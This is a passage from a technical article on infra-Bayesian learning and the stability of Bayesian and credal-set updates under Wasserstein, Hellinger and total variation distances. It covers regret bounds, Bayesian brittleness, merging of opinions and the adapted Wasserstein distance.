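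Their central quantity, the decision-estimation coefficient, is the lowest regret the agent can guarantee against every model close to its current estimate. A model is close if the square of this distance between it and the estimate, averaged over the agent's random choice of action, is at most ε². Appel and Kosoy use a "fuzzy" version, in which models slightly beyond the limit still count in part. If the coefficient shrinks like a power of ε, and some estimation method has small enough errors, then there is an algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm achieves regret of order T^q for any q < 1.

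Appel and Kosoy's upper bound on regret allows other measures of error, including the squared KR distance, W1². If no two outcomes are more than 1 apart, W1² is at most 2H², where H is the Hellinger distance, so an estimator that is accurate in H is also accurate in W1. But under W1 more models count as close to the estimate, including some that a single observation would rule out, so the resulting bound can be much weaker. The lower bound depends on the Hellinger distance, and Appel and Kosoy state that it can't be adapted to general measures of error.

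For infinite classes of models, the bounds depend on how many small balls are needed to cover the class, in the Hausdorff distance built from the Hellinger distance. Appel and Kosoy prove this for finitely many observations. With infinitely many, the number of balls can be infinite even for simple classes. For example, beliefs that are each certain of a different number from 0 to 1 are all at Hellinger distance 1 from each other, so no finite number of small balls covers them. In W1, 50 balls of radius 0.01 cover them.

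With these tools, they improve the bound for Kosoy's bandits with finitely many outcomes from Z² to Z. They also use a modified measure of error to study robust MDPs with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. Regret after T episodes is of order H√(S³AT), ignoring logarithms, compared with T^(2/3) growth in earlier work, but the algorithm isn't computationally efficient.

Both papers divide the agent's experience into rounds or episodes of fixed length, so they don't have to compare beliefs about infinite histories, for which total variation and Hellinger distances are too strict.

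### An implementation that uses no distance

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* describes a working agent for problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. The agent stores each hypothesis as a finite list of pairs (m, b), the corners of the full set. Updating is linear and creates no new corners, so the agent only has to update the list. It then computes the worst-case value of each policy in a finite set of candidates and picks the best one. A finite set of candidates always contains a best one, so this choice requires neither a metric nor a topology.

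In the paper's experiment, the infra-Bayesian agent chooses between two arms that give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, without knowing which is which. In risky worlds, the better arm also has a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The agent does not assign a probability to whether the world is risky. When 99% of worlds were risky, its median regret was 9.6, compared with about 610 for a Bayesian agent that put the chance of a risky world at 1% and always chose the arm with the highest expected reward. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the right prior. According to the paper, the infra-Bayesian agent's regret still grows linearly with time.

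A distance between policies would help to show how much the agent loses by considering only finitely many of them. In one experiment, based on Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts 10 in a closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box. An open box always contains 1. If the predictor is right with probability α and the agent takes only the closed box with probability p, the expected reward is

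10[(2α − 1)p + 1 − α] + 1 − p.

Taking only the closed box is best if α is above 0.55, and taking both boxes is best if α is below 0.55. The reward's slope in p is at most 9, so checking p in steps of 0.01 finds a reward within 0.045 of the best. In this problem the best p is 0 or 1, and the grid includes both, but the paper also applies the agent to problems where the best policy is random.

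## Whether close beliefs stay close after new evidence

The bounds so far compare beliefs at a single moment, but a learning agent keeps updating on what it observes. Because Bayes' rule divides by the probability of the observation, two beliefs that were close can be far apart after an unlikely observation.

### A bound for one update

Let L(x) be the likelihood of an observation when the outcome is x, a number between 0 and 1. Bayes' rule turns a belief μ into an updated belief μ_L, under which the expected value of f is μ(Lf)/μ(L). The denominator μ(L) is the probability that μ gave the observation, and statisticians call it the evidence. Suppose that no two outcomes are more than 1 apart, that L is Lipschitz with constant K, and that W1(μ, ν) = ε. Then, as long as both beliefs give the observation positive probability,

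W1(μ_L, ν_L) ≤ (1 + 2K)ε / μ(L).

To prove this, take a 1-Lipschitz f and shift it to have values between 0 and 1. Then

μ_L(f) − ν_L(f) = [μ(Lf) − ν(Lf)]/μ(L) + ν_L(f)·[ν(L) − μ(L)]/μ(L).

The product Lf has Lipschitz constant at most 1 + K, because f and L never exceed 1 and have Lipschitz constants 1 and K. By duality, the first term is at most (1 + K)ε/μ(L) and the second is at most Kε/μ(L).

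Suppose the outcomes are histories, the distance between two histories that agree for t steps is γ^t, and the observation is an n-step prefix. Then L is 1 on histories with that prefix and 0 elsewhere. A history with the prefix and one without it agree for at most n − 1 steps, so K is at most γ^(−(n−1)). With γ = 0.9, n = 10 and a prior probability of 0.01 for the prefix, K is 2.58 and the bound is 616ε. The bound therefore guarantees that the two beliefs end up within 0.01 of each other only if they start within about 0.000016.

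Shifting f so that ν_L(f) = 0 tightens the bound. The second term disappears and |f| is still at most 1, so the multiplier falls to (1 + K)/μ(L), or 358 in the example. It falls further when the evidence is a prefix. Histories that share the prefix are within γⁿ of each other, so the shifted f is at most γⁿ in absolute value on them, and Lf is 1-Lipschitz. The updated beliefs are therefore within ε/μ(L), or 100ε. If the agent restarts its discounting at the present step, distances between the remaining futures grow by a factor of γ^(−n), and the multiplier becomes 287.

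Sprungk (2019), in *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems*, proved a bound of the same kind for any complete separable space with a bounded metric. Under our assumptions, its simplest version is (1 + K)²ε divided by the square of the smaller evidence. That gives a multiplier of about 128,000 in the example, but Sprungk mainly wanted to show that the dependence is Lipschitz at all. For total variation, Sprungk gets a factor of 2/μ(L) with no smoothness condition on L. But total variation is often already 1 between priors over functions, such as the conductivity of rock at every point underground, because a small change to a parameter of the prior can leave the two priors with no overlap.

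The smoothness condition can't just be dropped for W1. Let μ put half its probability on 0.5 and half on 1, and let ν put half on 0.499 and half on 1. The W1 distance between them is 0.0005. If both agents learn that the value is at least 0.5, μ doesn't change and ν moves all its probability to 1, so the distance rises to 0.25. The evidence had probability 1 under μ, so the increase comes from the jump in L rather than from unlikely evidence. Sprungk also shows that for a positive, continuous likelihood the updated beliefs converge whenever the priors do, but gives no rate of convergence.

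### Why sensitivity grows with the data

As data accumulate, their marginal likelihood (the evidence) shrinks and all these bounds get worse. This is compatible with the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, which says that, under suitable conditions, Bayesians with different priors all end up near the truth. The theorem requires each prior to give some probability to every neighbourhood of the truth, and a tiny change to a prior can destroy that property.

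Sprungk's construction shows how updating can move close beliefs further apart. One prior is uniform on [0, 1]. The other is the same, except that all the probability within 0.01 of 0.5 is placed at 0.51. This moves 0.02 of the probability by 0.01 on average, so the priors are 0.0002 apart in W1. As observations point more and more precisely to 0.5, the first belief approaches certainty that the value is 0.5, and the second approaches certainty that it is 0.51. The W1 distance between them approaches 0.01, which is still small but is 50 times the distance between the priors, while their total variation distance tends to 1. If only the probability within 0.001 of 0.5 is moved, to 0.501, the factor is 500, and smaller intervals increase it without limit.

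Cvetković and Lie (2025), in *Upper and lower bounds for local Lipschitz stability of Bayesian posteriors*, give lower bounds that also divide by the evidence, and conclude that sensitivity generally increases as the evidence falls to zero. Upper bounds alone couldn't show this. But sensitivity doesn't increase for every pair of priors. For example, two priors that differ only in how they spread probability over outcomes the observation excludes lead to the same posterior.

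### When the evidence excludes what two beliefs share

Suppose two forecasters are each 99.9% sure that a light will always be green. Both give the remaining 0.1% to a light that starts red, but the first expects such a light to stay red and the second expects it to turn green at the next step and stay green. With γ = 0.9, their beliefs are 0.0009 apart. If the light starts red, both forecasters rule out the always-green case and disagree about every later step. Their distance becomes 0.9, exactly 1,000 times what it was, so the bound ε/μ(L) can't be improved.

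Total variation does no better, since it rises from 0.001 to 1 after the update. Any distance based on how much probability two beliefs share, or on how far apart the rest is, will be small when they disagree on only 0.001 of the probability, but it can become large when new evidence rules out everything they agreed on.

The infra-Bayesian update can be less exposed to this. If an agent with a credal set updates each member separately by Bayes' rule, a member that gave the observation probability 0.001 may move a thousand times as far as its neighbours in another set. The infra-Bayesian update divides all the cut-down members by the same number N, which was 0.5 in the earlier example with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. N lies between the lowest and highest probabilities that the members gave the observation, and depends on the agent's utility if the event doesn't happen. If two credal sets start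 at Hausdorff distance r, and the utility outside the event is 1-Lipschitz with values in [0, 1], an argument like the one above shows that the worst-case values of any 1-Lipschitz payoff between 0 and 1 differ by at most 4(1 + K)r/N after the update. If the utility outside the event is always 1, N is the highest of the members' probabilities, so a single member that gave the observation a low probability doesn't weaken the bound. If that utility is always 0, N is the lowest, and a single member that gave the observation probability 0.001 makes the bound a thousand times larger. In either case, the bound is weaker if every member gave the observation a low probability.

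### Brittleness

Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, proved much more alarming results. In their setting, a statistician wants to know some feature of an unknown distribution, such as its mean. The prior is a belief about which distribution in a model generated the data. The data are n independent samples, each measured to within δ.

The first theorem lets the distributions in the model change by a small amount, in total variation or in the Lévy–Prokhorov distance. It assumes only that the largest probability any of these distributions gives to a ball of radius δ goes to 0 with δ, so none of them concentrates on single points. However small the permitted change, if the measurements are precise enough, some permitted changes push the updated estimate to the top of the range possible under the original prior, and others push it to the bottom. This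 holds for every n and every data set.

The second theorem fixes the prior's beliefs about finitely many features, such as the first k moments, and leaves everything else open. Under weak conditions, the updated estimates again cover the whole range. For the mean of a distribution on [0, 1], with a uniform prior over the possible values of the first k moments, the estimate before any data is ½. After one data point, the highest possible estimate is at least

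1 − 4e(2kδ/e)^(1/(2k+1)).

The formula gives 0.99 for k = 1 and δ = 10^(−9). For k = 3, it reaches 0.99 only when δ falls to about 10^(−22), a resolution no instrument provides. The formula is only a lower bound, so estimates may become brittle at much coarser resolutions.

One of Owhadi and colleagues' examples shows the mechanism. A model has a parameter θ, uniform between 0 and 1, and θ close to 1 means that the unknown distribution has a mean close to 1. The single data point is ½. Suppose we take every distribution with θ below 0.999 and reduce its density in a very narrow interval around ½ to a billionth of what it was. This barely changes any of the distributions in total variation. But when ½ is observed, almost all values of θ become nearly impossible, and the estimated mean jumps from ½ to nearly 1.

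One objection is that nobody would choose such a prior without having seen the data. Owhadi and colleagues reply that the worst prior in a robustness analysis always depends on the data, so the objection would rule out robust Bayesian analysis as a whole. Another objection is that these priors make the actual data absurdly improbable. They test this by excluding such priors. Suppose we want the probability that a sample is at least ¾, and we know only that the unknown distribution's mean is ⅜ on average. Before we see the data, the highest possible answer is ½. If every distribution in the model gives the data the same probability, the highest answer stays ½, but we learn nothing from the data. If these probabilities may differ from a reference value by a factor of 2 either way, it rises to 0.8 in the limit of precise measurement, and with a factor of 10 it rises to 0.99. If the bound applies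 to each data point separately, a deviation of 10% is enough to reach 0.99 after 25 points. Owhadi and colleagues conclude that learning and robustness conflict.

Sprungk's reply is that brittleness and the stability bounds measure closeness differently. For two likelihoods L and L′ with the same prior μ, on a parameter space of diameter at most 1, the shifting trick gives

W1(μ_L, μ_L′) ≤ μ(|L − L′|)/μ(L).

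This compares the likelihoods of the observed data, averaged over the parameter. For each θ, the gap is tiny when averaged over all possible data, but at the observed point it removes nearly all of the likelihood for 99.9% of parameters, so the right-hand side is close to 1. In the second theorem, the priors that share k moments don't form a small ball around any one of them.

Small errors in initial beliefs matter less in finite problems. In an example from Owhadi and colleagues, a bag contains 101 fair coins and one that always lands heads. If a coin drawn at random lands heads ten times, the chance that it is the always-heads coin is 0.91, and slightly wrong guesses about the number of coins or their fairness hardly change this result. *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013) describes this robustness as already known when the samples come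 from a finite set or the class of priors is finite-dimensional.

Histories are an intermediate case, since each observation comes from a finite set but a history contains infinitely many observations. Suppose one agent expects fair tosses, and another otherwise agrees but gives a weight of one in a million to the hypothesis that the first 30 tosses will follow a particular pattern and all later tosses will be heads. If that pattern comes up, the second agent becomes 99.9% sure of heads from then on, but a fair coin has only about a one in a billion chance of producing the pattern.

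We can turn this into a general guarantee. Draw the first n steps from μ, and update both μ and ν on them. For any k > n, the average total variation distance between the updated beliefs about the first k steps is at most TV_k + TV_n, where TV_n is the distance between the original beliefs about the first n steps. The first term comes from differences in how μ and ν spread probability after each prefix, and the second from correcting for the different totals they gave the prefixes. Since TV_n ≤ TV_k, this is at most 2·TV_k. The prefix formula for W1 then gives

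average of W1 after the update ≤ 2·W1(μ, ν).

So an agent who trusts μ should expect little harm from having used ν, at least in the original metric. Restarting the discounting at step n again adds a factor of γ^(−n). The guarantee doesn't apply if the world follows neither belief, which is the case infra-Bayesianism was designed for.

### When opinions merge

Shared evidence can also bring distant beliefs together. According to Vovk's *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability* (2007), David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved what appears to be the first general theorem about this in 1962. Suppose the observations follow Q, an agent believes P, and Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, meaning that every event with probability 0 under P also has probability 0 under Q. Then, with probability 1 under Q, if P and Q are both conditioned on the observations so far, the total variation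 distance between their predictions for the entire future goes to zero as observations accumulate.

Under absolute continuity, the ratio Q(s)/P(s) for the observed prefix s converges almost surely to a positive finite limit. Once the ratio has almost stopped changing, no future event can favour one belief much over the other, so their predictions must nearly agree.

How close two beliefs are now is a poor guide to whether evidence will bring them closer. For example, if P is a mixture that gives 1% weight to Q and 99% to a completely different distribution, P and Q start at a total variation distance of up to 0.99, but they still merge. The coins with probabilities 0.5 and 0.501 start only 0.007 apart in W1 when γ = 0.99, and they never get any closer because neither agent learns anything from the tosses.

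*Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that absolute continuity is essentially necessary. If it fails, there are events E₁, E₂, … whose probability goes to 0 under P but stays above a fixed a > 0 under Q. At any time T there are only finitely many possible prefixes. If P gives each of them positive probability, then as k grows, P's updated probability of E_k goes to 0 after every prefix, while Q's updated probability, averaged over the prefixes, stays above a. So there is no time T at which the updated beliefs are close in total variation after nearly all prefixes.

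This requirement is severe. An agent with a uniform prior over a coin's bias gives probability 0 to the event that the long-run share of heads is exactly ½. If the coin is fair, the agent's belief never merges with the truth in Blackwell and Dubins's sense, and the total variation distance between them stays at 1. Yet after 250,000 tosses, the agent's estimate of the bias is typically off by only about 0.001, and its predictions for the next hundred tosses are nearly right.

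In 1988 Anthony D'Aristotile, Persi Diaconis and David Freedman studied weaker forms of merging, based on distances for weak convergence instead of total variation. For histories, we can use W1 between beliefs about the remaining future. Beliefs then merge if, for every fixed k, the difference between their predictions for the next k steps shrinks to zero. In this sense, the beliefs of the agent with the uniform prior do merge with the fair-coin distribution. With γ = 0.99, the distance after 250,000 tosses is typically about 0.01 or less. Vovk looks only one step ahead and gets explicit prediction strategies without assuming that a probability distribution generates the data.

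### Acting on what one observes

The KR distance can be misleading when an agent needs to judge, before any evidence arrives, how much its future observations will be worth. Suppose the agent sees a signal x₁ and then a fair coin toss x₂, which is 1 or −1. In the first world, the signal is 1/n before a toss of 1 and −1/n before a toss of −1. In the second world, it is always 0. Measure the distance between two outcomes by adding the differences in signal and toss. The KR distance between the two worlds is then 1/n, because we can match equal tosses and move each signal by 1/n. But an agent who guesses the toss after seeing the signal is always right in the first world and right half the time in the second, however large n is.

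The plan that achieves 1/n cheats, in a sense. It matches the constant signal to 1/n or −1/n according to a toss that hasn't happened yet. The adapted Wasserstein distance, AW, forbids this. It allows only couplings in which, once we know one process's past, the other process's past tells us nothing more about the first one's future, and the same with the roles swapped. For one signal followed by one outcome, it is

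AW(μ, ν) = inf over couplings of the signals x₁ and y₁ of the expected value of d(x₁, y₁) + W1(μ(·|x₁), ν(·|y₁)),

where μ(·|x₁) is the distribution of the outcome given the signal. In the example, the signals cost 1/n to match. After that we have to turn certainty about the toss into a fair coin, which moves probability ½ over a distance of 2. So AW = 1 + 1/n, and it doesn't shrink to zero.

AW bounds the difference in value between the two worlds when, for each action, the payoff is 1-Lipschitz in the outcome. An agent in the first world who sees x₁ can draw an imaginary signal y₁ from the coupling and take the action that is best after y₁ in the second world. The agent can use this strategy because y₁ carries no information about the real future beyond what x₁ gives. Its expected payoff falls short of the best expected payoff in the second world by at most AW. The bettor's payoff has Lipschitz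 constant ½, so the bound is ½ + 1/(2n), and the actual difference is ½.

Much of this theory comes from mathematical finance. *Stability of the Weak Martingale Optimal Transport Problem* (2021) describes the weak topology as too weak to make the values of optimal stopping and utility maximisation continuous. Optimal stopping means choosing when to collect a payoff, such as when to sell a share. *All Adapted Topologies are Equal* (2019) proves that, in discrete time, convergence in the adapted distance is equivalent to the convergence that makes stopping values continuous, and that the stopping value changes by at most the payoff's Lipschitz constant times a causal version of the distance. *The Wasserstein space of stochastic processes* (2021) proves a corresponding bound for processes that also carry information beyond their own past. *The Wasserstein Space of Stochastic Processes in Continuous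 Time* (2025) extends the theory to continuous time.

With finitely many possible observations and the history metric, the problem disappears, because two different signals can't be arbitrarily close. To see how much W1 can underestimate AW, build a coupling step by step, always keeping the next observations equal with the highest possible probability. The chance of separating at step k is at most the average total variation distance between the two next-step predictions, which is at most 2·TV_k by the averaging argument above. Adding up the costs gives

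W1 ≤ AW ≤ 2·W1/(1 − γ).

The two distances therefore have the same convergent sequences, although the factor is 200 when γ = 0.99. For the fair coin and the coin with a 0.6 chance of heads, W1 is 0.58 and AW is 0.92. The best coupling for W1 breaks the rule, since knowing the biased coin's first toss changes the odds for the fair coin's second toss.

Rounding a real-valued signal to a grid also makes the observations finite, but the agent can then use only the differences that survive rounding. Signals of 0.01 and −0.01 both become 0 when rounded to the nearest tenth, so a bettor who sees only the rounded signal wins half the time in both worlds. When rounded to the nearest hundredth, they become different symbols at distance 1 from each other.

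### Repeated updates of credal sets

Caprio and colleagues study whether repeated updates to a credal set, or set of beliefs, converge. They treat an update as any rule that turns one credal set over a compact space into another, and prove that a rule continuous in the Hausdorff distance leaves at least one credal set unchanged. The proof represents each set by a list of its best-case values, which turns the space of credal sets into a compact convex set, and then applies the Schauder–Tychonoff fixed-point theorem. A stronger condition, that the rule strictly reduces the distance between any two different credal sets, is enough to ensure that there is only one fixed set and that every starting set converges to it.

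Bayes' rule meets the first condition but not the second. Caprio and colleagues consider an agent that updates every belief in its credal set with each of finitely many positive, continuous likelihoods and then adds all mixtures of the results. This rule is continuous, but the sets it leaves unchanged can be uninformative. The set of all beliefs is one of them, so an agent that starts in complete ignorance stays there whatever it observes. A set that contains only a belief certain of one outcome is also left unchanged.

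The current version of the paper shows that a Bayesian update with a likelihood bounded away from zero leaves the distance between beliefs unchanged in Hilbert's projective metric, which compares ratios of probabilities. An earlier version had argued that the update brings beliefs strictly closer in this metric. Suppose one agent gives a hypothesis odds of 1 to 99 and another gives it 3 to 97. Evidence that favours the hypothesis by 99 to 1 multiplies both odds by 99, so the second agent's odds are still about three times the first's, but the difference between their probabilities grows from 0.02 to 0.25.

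Caprio and colleagues prove more about updates that preserve inclusion, meaning that if one credal set contains another, its update contains the other's update. Suppose such an update is continuous and maps every credal set between a lower bound A and an upper bound B to a set that is also between them. Repeating the update from A leads to the smallest set in that range that the update leaves unchanged, and repeating it from B leads to the largest. The result extends to agents whose update rule changes from step to step. We compare the agent's set at each step with the results of two other rules. One takes the intersection of all the results the permitted rules could give, and the other takes the smallest credal set that contains them all. If both comparison rules are continuous, every sequence of updates approaches the range between their limits, at a rate that doesn't depend on the order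 of the updates.

In a daily version of the earlier coin example, someone either leaves the coin as it is or tosses it again, with equal probability. On some days the chance that a toss lands heads is known to lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and on others only between 0.3 and 0.7. If an agent starts in complete ignorance about whether the coin shows heads, its credal set will always include every probability from 0.4 to 0.6. In the long run, whatever the order of the days, the set will include almost nothing outside the range from 0.3 to 0.7. It may never converge to a single interval, because the two kinds of day can alternate forever.
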